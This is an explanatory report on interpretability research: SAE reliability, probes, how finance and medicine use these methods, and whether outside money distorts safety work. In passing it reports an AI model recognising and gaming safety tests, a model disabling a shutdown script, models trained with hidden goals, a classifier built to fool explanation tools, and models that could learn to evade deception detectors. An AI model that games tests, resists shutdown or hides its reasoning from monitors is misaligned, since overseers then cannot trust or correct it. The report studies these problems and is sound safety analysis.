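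Two SAEs of a small model, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent of them. For SAEs of Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs of the small model, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

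A keyword search of one SAE therefore covers only one sample. Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature in a mortgage model, but they might have found one with another random start. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, so agreement between two of those SAEs about a feature is weaker evidence than it appears.

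Song, Muhamed and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reply in *Position* (2025) that SAEs can be much more consistent. In SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features, matched features had an average similarity of 0.80, which does not mean that 80 per cent of features were shared. The team picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so this figure is close to a best case. Song and colleagues found this type of SAE more stable than the older kind, whereas Paulo and Belrose had found it less stable, but the two teams used different measures and sizes of SAE.

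The most useful result for outsiders is that the rarest features are the least likely to reappear. Features active fewer than about two and a half times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A hospital interested in an unusual disease, or a lawyer interested in an unusual defence, would be relying on these rare features.

### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

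A feature can reappear every time and still have the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seem to detect step-by-step reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activity on worked solutions with activity on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds to those words can look like one that detects reasoning.

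Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to represent words that often appear in reasoning, rather than the reasoning itself. An SAE can represent a recurring word with one feature. Reasoning takes many forms, so an SAE would need many weakly active features to represent it, and the training penalty on active features pushes those towards zero.

One study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 features in each that best separated reasoning from other text. It inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active. That range includes small effects and counts the most successful of several ways of inserting the words. If only large effects count, the range is 23 to 66 per cent in the 14 main combinations, which is still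 far too many to trust the labels that describe these features as detecting reasoning.

For 248 of the features that resisted, the team had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and others reworded real reasoning so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 features passed. Many activated on phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down".

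The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples and also made the final judgment, so a feature that was right most of the time could fail. Ma and colleagues accept that a model may spread reasoning over many features, or represent it in ways an SAE cannot capture. The result is still evidence against the common practice of naming a single feature from the texts that activate it most.

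Other fields could copy the word-insertion test cheaply, for example to check whether Zhang and Ashley's legal features respond to more than stock phrases.

### Comparisons with simple probes

SAEs take a lot of computing to train, so it matters whether they outperform probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two at detecting harmful intent in users' requests and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Ordinary probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Classifiers limited to a few SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

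As a result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless. The change of direction it announced that December is consistent with this decision. The team still did some work on SAEs, and released a second Gemma Scope collection in 2025, which Ma and colleagues used for their tests.

SAEs did worse in some comparisons but better in Goodfire's tests on Rakuten's customer messages. The data or the task may explain the difference. A company with labelled examples can train both methods to see which works better for its own use.

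A probe can only detect concepts that someone has already labelled, whereas an SAE can at least produce a list of candidates when nobody knows what to look for. Most of the applied studies, however, looked for known concepts such as credit risk, race or a particular disease. A probe is the natural baseline for these studies, and an SAE that cannot outperform it needs some other justification.

### What a validator, a trialist or a judge would ask for

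These tests mostly measure whether an explanation accurately describes a model and whether the method would produce the same explanation again. People outside the field often need other evidence. The table compares what interpretability papers tend to report with what three outside readers would probably want, based on the rules and practices of their fields.

| Evidence | Interpretability papers | Bank validator | Clinical trialist | Judge |
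|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the model | Usually report it for circuits, less often for features | Helpful for assessing the design, but other evidence can take its place | Not essential if the tool works in patients | Essential if an expert testifies about why the model made a decision |
| Error rates on new cases | Sometimes report them for the method, rarely for decisions about people | Would ask how predictions compare with what happened | Would ask about new patients | Would ask how often the expert's method misleads |
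| Stability over time | Rarely report it, though some test new samples or training runs | Would ask for monitoring after launch | Would ask again if the model or the patients changed | Would want results from the version that made the decision |
| Independent replication | Available for a few well-known circuits | Would want a review by people who did not build the model | Would want results from other hospitals | Would give it weight without always requiring it |

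A blood test that works in thousands of new patients is useful even if the explanation that led to it was wrong about the model. Someone running a clinical trial could therefore do without the kind of evidence that interpretability papers report most often.

The indirect object circuit has some of the best evidence in the field. When Zhang and Nanda later applied different methods to the same task, all the attention heads they flagged were already in the circuit, a partial replication. But a bank's validator still couldn't tell from this evidence how often an explanation based on the circuit would be wrong about a new kind of sentence.

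"Replication" also means different things to these readers. A machine-learning researcher can rerun published code on the same model and get nearly the same number. A clinical trial researcher would regard that as a check of the calculations, and would want new patients and preferably a new team. Resampling falls between the two because it varies the examples but draws them all from the original set.

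The largest gap is probably stability over time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard compared a Llama model with a version further trained to follow instructions, and found that circuits varied about equally in the two. A bank would need to know whether a circuit still describes its model after an update, so it would have to repeat the search each time. By the standard Méloux and colleagues propose, that means at least a hundred searches per update.

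## How outside use affects the research agenda

A drug company looking for biomarkers and a safety researcher looking for deception can use the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they would want to improve it in different ways. As banks, hospitals and biotechnology firms adopt these methods, they could strengthen the safety research behind them or draw people away from it.

### What would count as help or distortion

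Outside use helps the research if it brings more people or money to safety questions such as detecting deception, or if it makes stricter tests standard. It distorts the research if people leave those questions for more marketable ones, or if weaker tests become acceptable. Judging either effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without outside users, which nobody can observe directly.

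Outside funding can also lower the share of researchers working on safety while raising their number. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 80 of them working on safety, and outside money brings in 100 more, of whom 20 work on safety. The share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, while the number rises from 80 to 100. Which figure someone quotes would depend on whether they worry that the field is losing its purpose or want more safety research done.

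### The precedent of SHAP and LIME

Lenders already use explanation tools that came from research. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), both common in credit, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, notes that such methods identify which inputs matter but not the computations that connect them to the output.

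LIME makes many altered copies of a loan application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP measures how much the output changes when the model is given each fact, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a model's average score is 50 with neither income nor debt, 60 with income alone, 65 with debt alone and 90 with both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 17.5. Debt's is 22.5, and the two add up to the full rise of 40.

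Both tools test the model on artificial applications, many of which look odd, such as an 18-year-old with thirty years in the same job. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used this weakness to deceive the tools, in a paper called *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier that first checks whether an application looks real:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real application} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

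In a test on German loan data, a model applied a biased rule, based on the applicant's sex, to real applicants. It mostly applied a harmless rule when explanation tools probed it, so the tools could report that sex hardly mattered. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

One of the team, Sameer Singh, had helped invent LIME. So researchers close to the tool exposed the flaw about four years after LIME appeared, using data from the fields where people relied on it. This gives some support to the idea that outside use attracts useful scrutiny. But lenders went on using both tools, so the tools' popularity evidently didn't depend on passing this test. The episode can't show whether lenders changed what researchers worked on, since a popular academic tool would probably have attracted critics anyway.

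Activation patching is less vulnerable to this trick when the two prompts are ordinary sentences. A supplier could still train a model to behave well on the prompts that auditors normally use. Some models already do something similar without a dishonest supplier, because they have learned to detect tests.

### Where stricter tests came from

Customers ought to demand good evidence, because they can compare an interpretability tool with cheaper alternatives. Barez and colleagues report that a written instruction often controls a model better than methods that alter its activations, so a customer who tried both might well choose the instruction. Goodfire's tests for Rakuten show this pressure, because they included the alternatives a customer would consider.

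So far, safety researchers have done more than banks to make sure interpretability methods are compared with simpler baselines. Most outside studies did not push for such comparisons. Tatsat and Shater steered a model towards credit risk without trying a better prompt, and neither they nor the Discover team compared their methods with a simple word search. The best-known comparison between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and plain probes came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which was trying to detect harmful requests.

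Outside users also check explanations less often than the argument that they help research suggests. Biologists can test these explanations in a laboratory, but fewer than 3 per cent of the genomics studies that Zhou and colleagues surveyed did so. Interpretability researchers, for their part, have corrected one another without outside users. Barez and colleagues describe a series of papers on small networks that learned a problem in abstract algebra. A 2023 paper explained the networks' algorithm, a 2024 paper called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found gaps in both.

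The field's own standards are uneven, so it is hard to blame outsiders for lowering them. According to the survey, researchers often validate their methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing", and use words such as "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" by 2024, when there were hardly any studies from banks or hospitals. The Barclays paper added to existing confusion by redefining attribution patching.

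Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to support its causal claims. They also distinguish showing that an intervention changes a behaviour from showing that researchers have found the mechanism behind it, which is much harder. By this definition, the study of trade-secret factors and most work on naming X-ray features are not yet mechanistic.

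### New kinds of model and a shared tool

There is a stronger case that outside use helps by widening the range of models studied. Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, and the survey lists their transfer to other designs as an open problem. Finance researchers have already examined a model of market data built on one such design, Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back with attention. Evo 2, the DNA model that Goodfire studied with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic, also relies mainly on components other than attention.

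If a method works on models of language, DNA and share prices, researchers have more reason to think it will work on future model designs. Outside users can provide this evidence without caring about safety, but they have to publish their failures as well as their successes, which biotechnology firms may have commercial reasons not to do.

Outside income could also pay for tools that serve both commercial and safety work. Tom McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published with its funding announcement in February 2026, describes plans for interpretability agents, AI systems that investigate other models. Goodfire wants them to extract scientific knowledge from models of biology and chemistry, and to check language models for bad behaviour before release. If the plan works, drug companies would in effect subsidise a safety tool. Goodfire has not yet shown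 that an agent good at extracting scientific knowledge is also good at finding bad behaviour.

An agent that finds one useful biomarker has succeeded even if it misses ninety-nine others, but an agent that looks for deception has to find nearly everything. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an audit that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no deception, when the deception could be in the other 70 per cent. Customers who pay for discoveries give a company little reason to work on the unexamined part.

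### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The most visible change in the research agenda came from Google DeepMind. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it had dropped near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now aims to do whatever best prepares for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues give two broad reasons for the change. The first is that AI had progressed quickly, bringing new problems and new opportunities to study them. The second is that the field's record had been mixed, with some useful applications but no sign that anyone was close to understanding a whole model.

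Their leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers fixed a broken safety test without explaining most of what the model was doing, and simple steering worked at least as well as SAEs.

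The DeepMind team now ties its work to "proxy tasks", which researchers can measure on today's models and which should track a goal that matters for future ones. One such task comes from a study in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly reasons about lying would score well on a test full of such cases but miss lies told without that reasoning.

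It also advises researchers to try the easiest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. In one experiment, the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

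Nanda and colleagues accept that this broader approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but say the label doesn't matter to them. In the comments under the post, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's usefulness before developing it, and argued that planning around near-term payoffs steers people away from important discoveries. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

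*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability research takes a lot of resources, so if researchers judge it against less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. On this view, such comparisons help a bank choose a good tool but harm the science.

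Both can be right, because the value of a baseline depends on the purpose. A company that wants to detect phone numbers in messages should buy the cheapest detector that works. Someone looking for a hidden goal may not know what to put in the test set. The exercise with blinded teams partly addresses the objection, because it measures whether researchers can find something they did not know to look for, and baseline methods can be tested the same way.

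In their survey, Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach, which seeks a complete understanding, as more robust to deceptive models than the pragmatic one. This rating rests on their judgement rather than on measurements. But they also note that ambitious research still gets most of its results in small, controlled settings.

### Did outside demand influence DeepMind?

Neither of the two reasons DeepMind's team gives involves banks or hospitals, and the dates fit its account. The team published its disappointing SAE results in March 2025. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had stopped hoping for a full reverse-engineering of AI models. Outside interest happened to grow in the same months. Goodfire raised 50 million dollars in April, and the Barclays paper appeared soon afterwards.

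Outside demand probably did not drive the change, because the team did not move towards outsiders' problems or the models they study. Its examples are about test awareness, hidden goals and resistance to shutdown. It also says that work on tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, which Discover's researchers used for all their experiments, now needs a stronger justification because the results may not carry over to advanced systems.

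The team's fear that AGI may arrive soon is a better explanation for its pragmatic turn. The team wants to know within about two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and the talk summarised in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, connects the new approach to concrete safety goals. Commercial pressure would also favour quick, measurable results, so the two causes are easy to confuse from the research alone.

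Demand from inside Google may have partly influenced the research agenda. Google sells AI models and needs to stop people from misusing them, and Nanda has written that probes for detecting misuse are the only important application of model internals that anyone has really demonstrated. A team whose probes are put into use while its SAEs disappoint has an obvious reason to work more on probes. But this is a guess about motives, and a developer protecting its own models has little to do with the spread of these methods to other industries.

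### Choosing what a model learns

The strongest dispute about distortion of the research agenda concerns Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability during training as well as afterwards, an approach it calls intentional design. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire founders, describes intentional design as a new pillar of the company's research.

Ordinary training adjusts a model towards everything in a piece of text, including things its developer didn't intend to teach. The essay gives the example of a text that does simple maths in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the lessons, Goodfire scores each SAE feature by how much the training step pushes on it:

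$$s_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{j,t} \, (f_j \cdot g_t)$$

Here *c* is the feature's strength at token *t*, *f* is its direction, *g* is the gradient at that token, and *T* is the number of tokens. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction lines up with the change training is about to make. In the example, features for maths, pirate speech and phrases beginning with "So" all score highly. The developer could then keep the maths and discard the rest.

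If the developer simply removes the pirate direction from the gradient, the model finds another way to represent pirate speech, because training on the data still rewards it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the model learns from the data.

Goodfire's main evidence comes from training a model to hallucinate less. A probe detects invented claims, and the model gets a reward for avoiding them. Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't escape detection by rearranging its own activations. It has to change what it writes, though it could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

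### Spoiling the test

Satya Benson's *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), published the day after the essay appeared, raised the main objection, which is that optimising a model against an interpretability tool eventually makes the tool useless. Some people in AI safety call this kind of optimisation "the most forbidden technique". If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, the model may stop having them, or it may keep having them in a form the detector misses.

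Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of them without any false alarms. A developer who uses it only as a final test rejects those 18, leaving 82 models, of which 2 (about 2 per cent) are deceptive. Now suppose the developer instead trains every model until the detector no longer flags it, and half of the 18 become honest while the other half learn to evade the detector. All 100 models pass, and 11 of them are deceptive. That is fewer than the original 20, but a model that passes is more than four times as likely to be deceptive as one that passed when the detector was used only as a final test.

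A commenter on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, a post apparently by Nanda, argues that training against a model's internals is riskier than training against its behaviour. A developer that trains against bad behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and can check the activations if that reasoning becomes unreliable. If it trains directly against the activations, it has no other check to fall back on.

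The post accepts this danger but argues that researchers should find out how serious it is. Training against a simple probe might leave a more complex one working. Training against a frozen probe is probably safer than retraining the probe every hundred steps, because retraining keeps pushing the model towards representations that no probe of that kind can read. The post also questions whether there is much to lose, since its author trusts no existing lie detector and Anthropic had only recently begun to include interpretability in its published safety assessments.

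People in the discussion disagreed about how soon this could matter. The post predicts that the largest developers won't adopt the technique soon, because it would be very hard to add to their training systems. One commenter thought a competent engineer could add a probe in a few days. Another expected companies to use any technique that helped their products unless somebody had already proved it harmful, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

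### Goodfire's reply

Goodfire proposes training models with one set of tools and testing them with another. Training uses its tools constantly, so it needs ones that take little compute, such as SAEs. The final test is run rarely, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, such as interpretability agents that spend a long time on a single model. In the example above, a second detector that caught 90 per cent of the 11 remaining deceptive models would leave about one.

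The second test adds very little unless the second tool can detect models that the first one misses, such as the nine that learned to hide. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so training against one of them could defeat the others as well. It hopes that more flexible tools will do better, and says that all the proposed solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them on an advanced model.

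The hidden-goal exercise would be a good way to test the reply. Researchers could plant goals in a set of models, train half of them against one tool, and see whether investigators with a different tool find the goals equally often in both halves. The hallucination result is encouraging but doesn't replace this test, because it used a single detector and a problem unrelated to strategic deception.

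In a LessWrong discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath went further than the essay, saying he would endorse the technique in a risky setting, such as training one of the most advanced models, only after finding a strong solution to this problem. Rosa Del Mar (2026), summarising an interview from the following month, reports that Goodfire would for now avoid using the technique to reduce deception and focus on measurable problems such as hallucinations.

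This policy is sensible, but it also shows how hard it is to recognise distortion of the research agenda. The stated reason for working on hallucinations and leaving deception alone is to avoid damaging oversight, yet the same choice can look like a move from oversight to performance. Customers also want fewer hallucinations, so the choice serves both safety and profit, and an observer can't tell from it which mattered more to the company.

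### Who would buy it?

Critics in the same discussion suspected that Goodfire would eventually sell the technique to the largest AI developers, because they couldn't see how else investors would get their money back. McGrath replied that these companies would make terrible customers. He argued that there are so few that each would want exclusive rights, and that any deal large enough to be worthwhile would give the buyer a strong reason to build the technology itself.

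He still would not rule out selling to them, since Goodfire might want to offer monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless, or a training method that had passed strict tests. One critic objected that such a company was more likely to buy Goodfire than to hire it. OpenAI did explore acquiring Goodfire a few months later, The Information reported, and OpenAI's recent security breaches suggest it may have wanted the tools for oversight.

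Nanda thought that training on interpretability was one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two other Goodfire employees, however, describe post-training (the later stages, which shape a model's behaviour) as "the first big wedge" into the market. Both accounts could be accurate if post-training is Goodfire's way into the market but not its main business.

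If McGrath is right, outside customers may reduce the risk. Income from biomarkers and genetic variants lets a company keep a dangerous training method off the market when it might otherwise have to sell it. Goodfire publishes no breakdown of its revenue, so outsiders cannot check how much protection this income provides. Its commercial position has also lost it some trust. The critic pointed to agreements that had barred employees from criticising the company, and McGrath replied that Goodfire no longer included them in its standard paperwork.

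### Money, jobs and paper topics

There seems to be no public data on how interpretability funding, jobs or papers divide between safety and other uses over time. Goodfire has announced three funding rounds totaling $207 million, but that money pays for all of the company's work, including safety research and biotechnology. When themanxloiner asked how the latest round, $150 million, compared with all other interpretability funding, nobody who replied gave a figure.

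Funders of AI safety work helped pay for Ahsan and Wallace's study of racial bias in medical models and for the Bank of England researchers' mortgage study. In these cases, money moved from AI safety into applied research, the opposite of the direction critics fear. Both teams reported clearly where their methods fell short. Safety funders may choose careful researchers or encourage careful work, but two studies are too few to tell these explanations apart or show that either is common.

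Evidence about jobs is equally thin. Of the two employees in the Goodfire podcast, one came from the hedge fund Two Sigma and the other from the software company Palantir, where the latter had worked with health systems. Their moves brought people from finance and health into interpretability. McGrath was already an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, so his move changed where he worked more than it changed the size of the field. Judging whether such moves help safety requires knowing what each person would otherwise have worked on.

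Lists of research topics are a little more informative. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six programmes by aim: quick safety measures, complete understanding, theories of how models learn, control over training, models that explain themselves, and automation. None is defined by an outside industry. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* likewise describes pragmatic interpretability as work on safety-critical problems, such as hidden goals. Both surveys set out to cover safety, however, so they would leave out researchers who had moved from safety to finance.

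A more convincing study would track individual researchers' topics and tests before and after they took money from an outside industry, and compare these researchers with similar ones who didn't. If the funded researchers wrote less about deception or stopped using baselines while the others continued as before, that would be good evidence that the funding distorted their work.

### Has deception lost attention?

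Deception is still a prominent topic for the groups whose research choices are public. DeepMind's team wants tasks that would reveal whether a model is scheming, and Anthropic used steering to stop a model from gaming its tests. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that better tools would have helped OpenAI trace a related problem in ChatGPT. Before one release, OpenAI's testers noticed that the model felt "off" but couldn't find the cause. The problem turned out to be excessive flattery of users. In late 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of the outside organisations to assess its models.

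Goodfire develops ways to train models on their internals and also helps check whether other models are safe, which gives the dispute over such training practical consequences. If it used the same tools to train and assess the same model, its assessment would lose much of its value. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking Goodfire which tools were used on a model during training, and by giving the final test to someone who had not used them.

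Attention to safety research is easier to measure than progress in it. Barez and colleagues write that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is "largely untested", and they warn that money spent on interpretability could delay simpler safeguards. If they are right, moving some researchers from interpretability to biology might reduce safety very little, and moving them to better behavioural tests might improve it. Outside use could therefore reduce the number of people studying deception through a model's internals without making anyone less safe. Neither side of the argument has examined this possibility closely.
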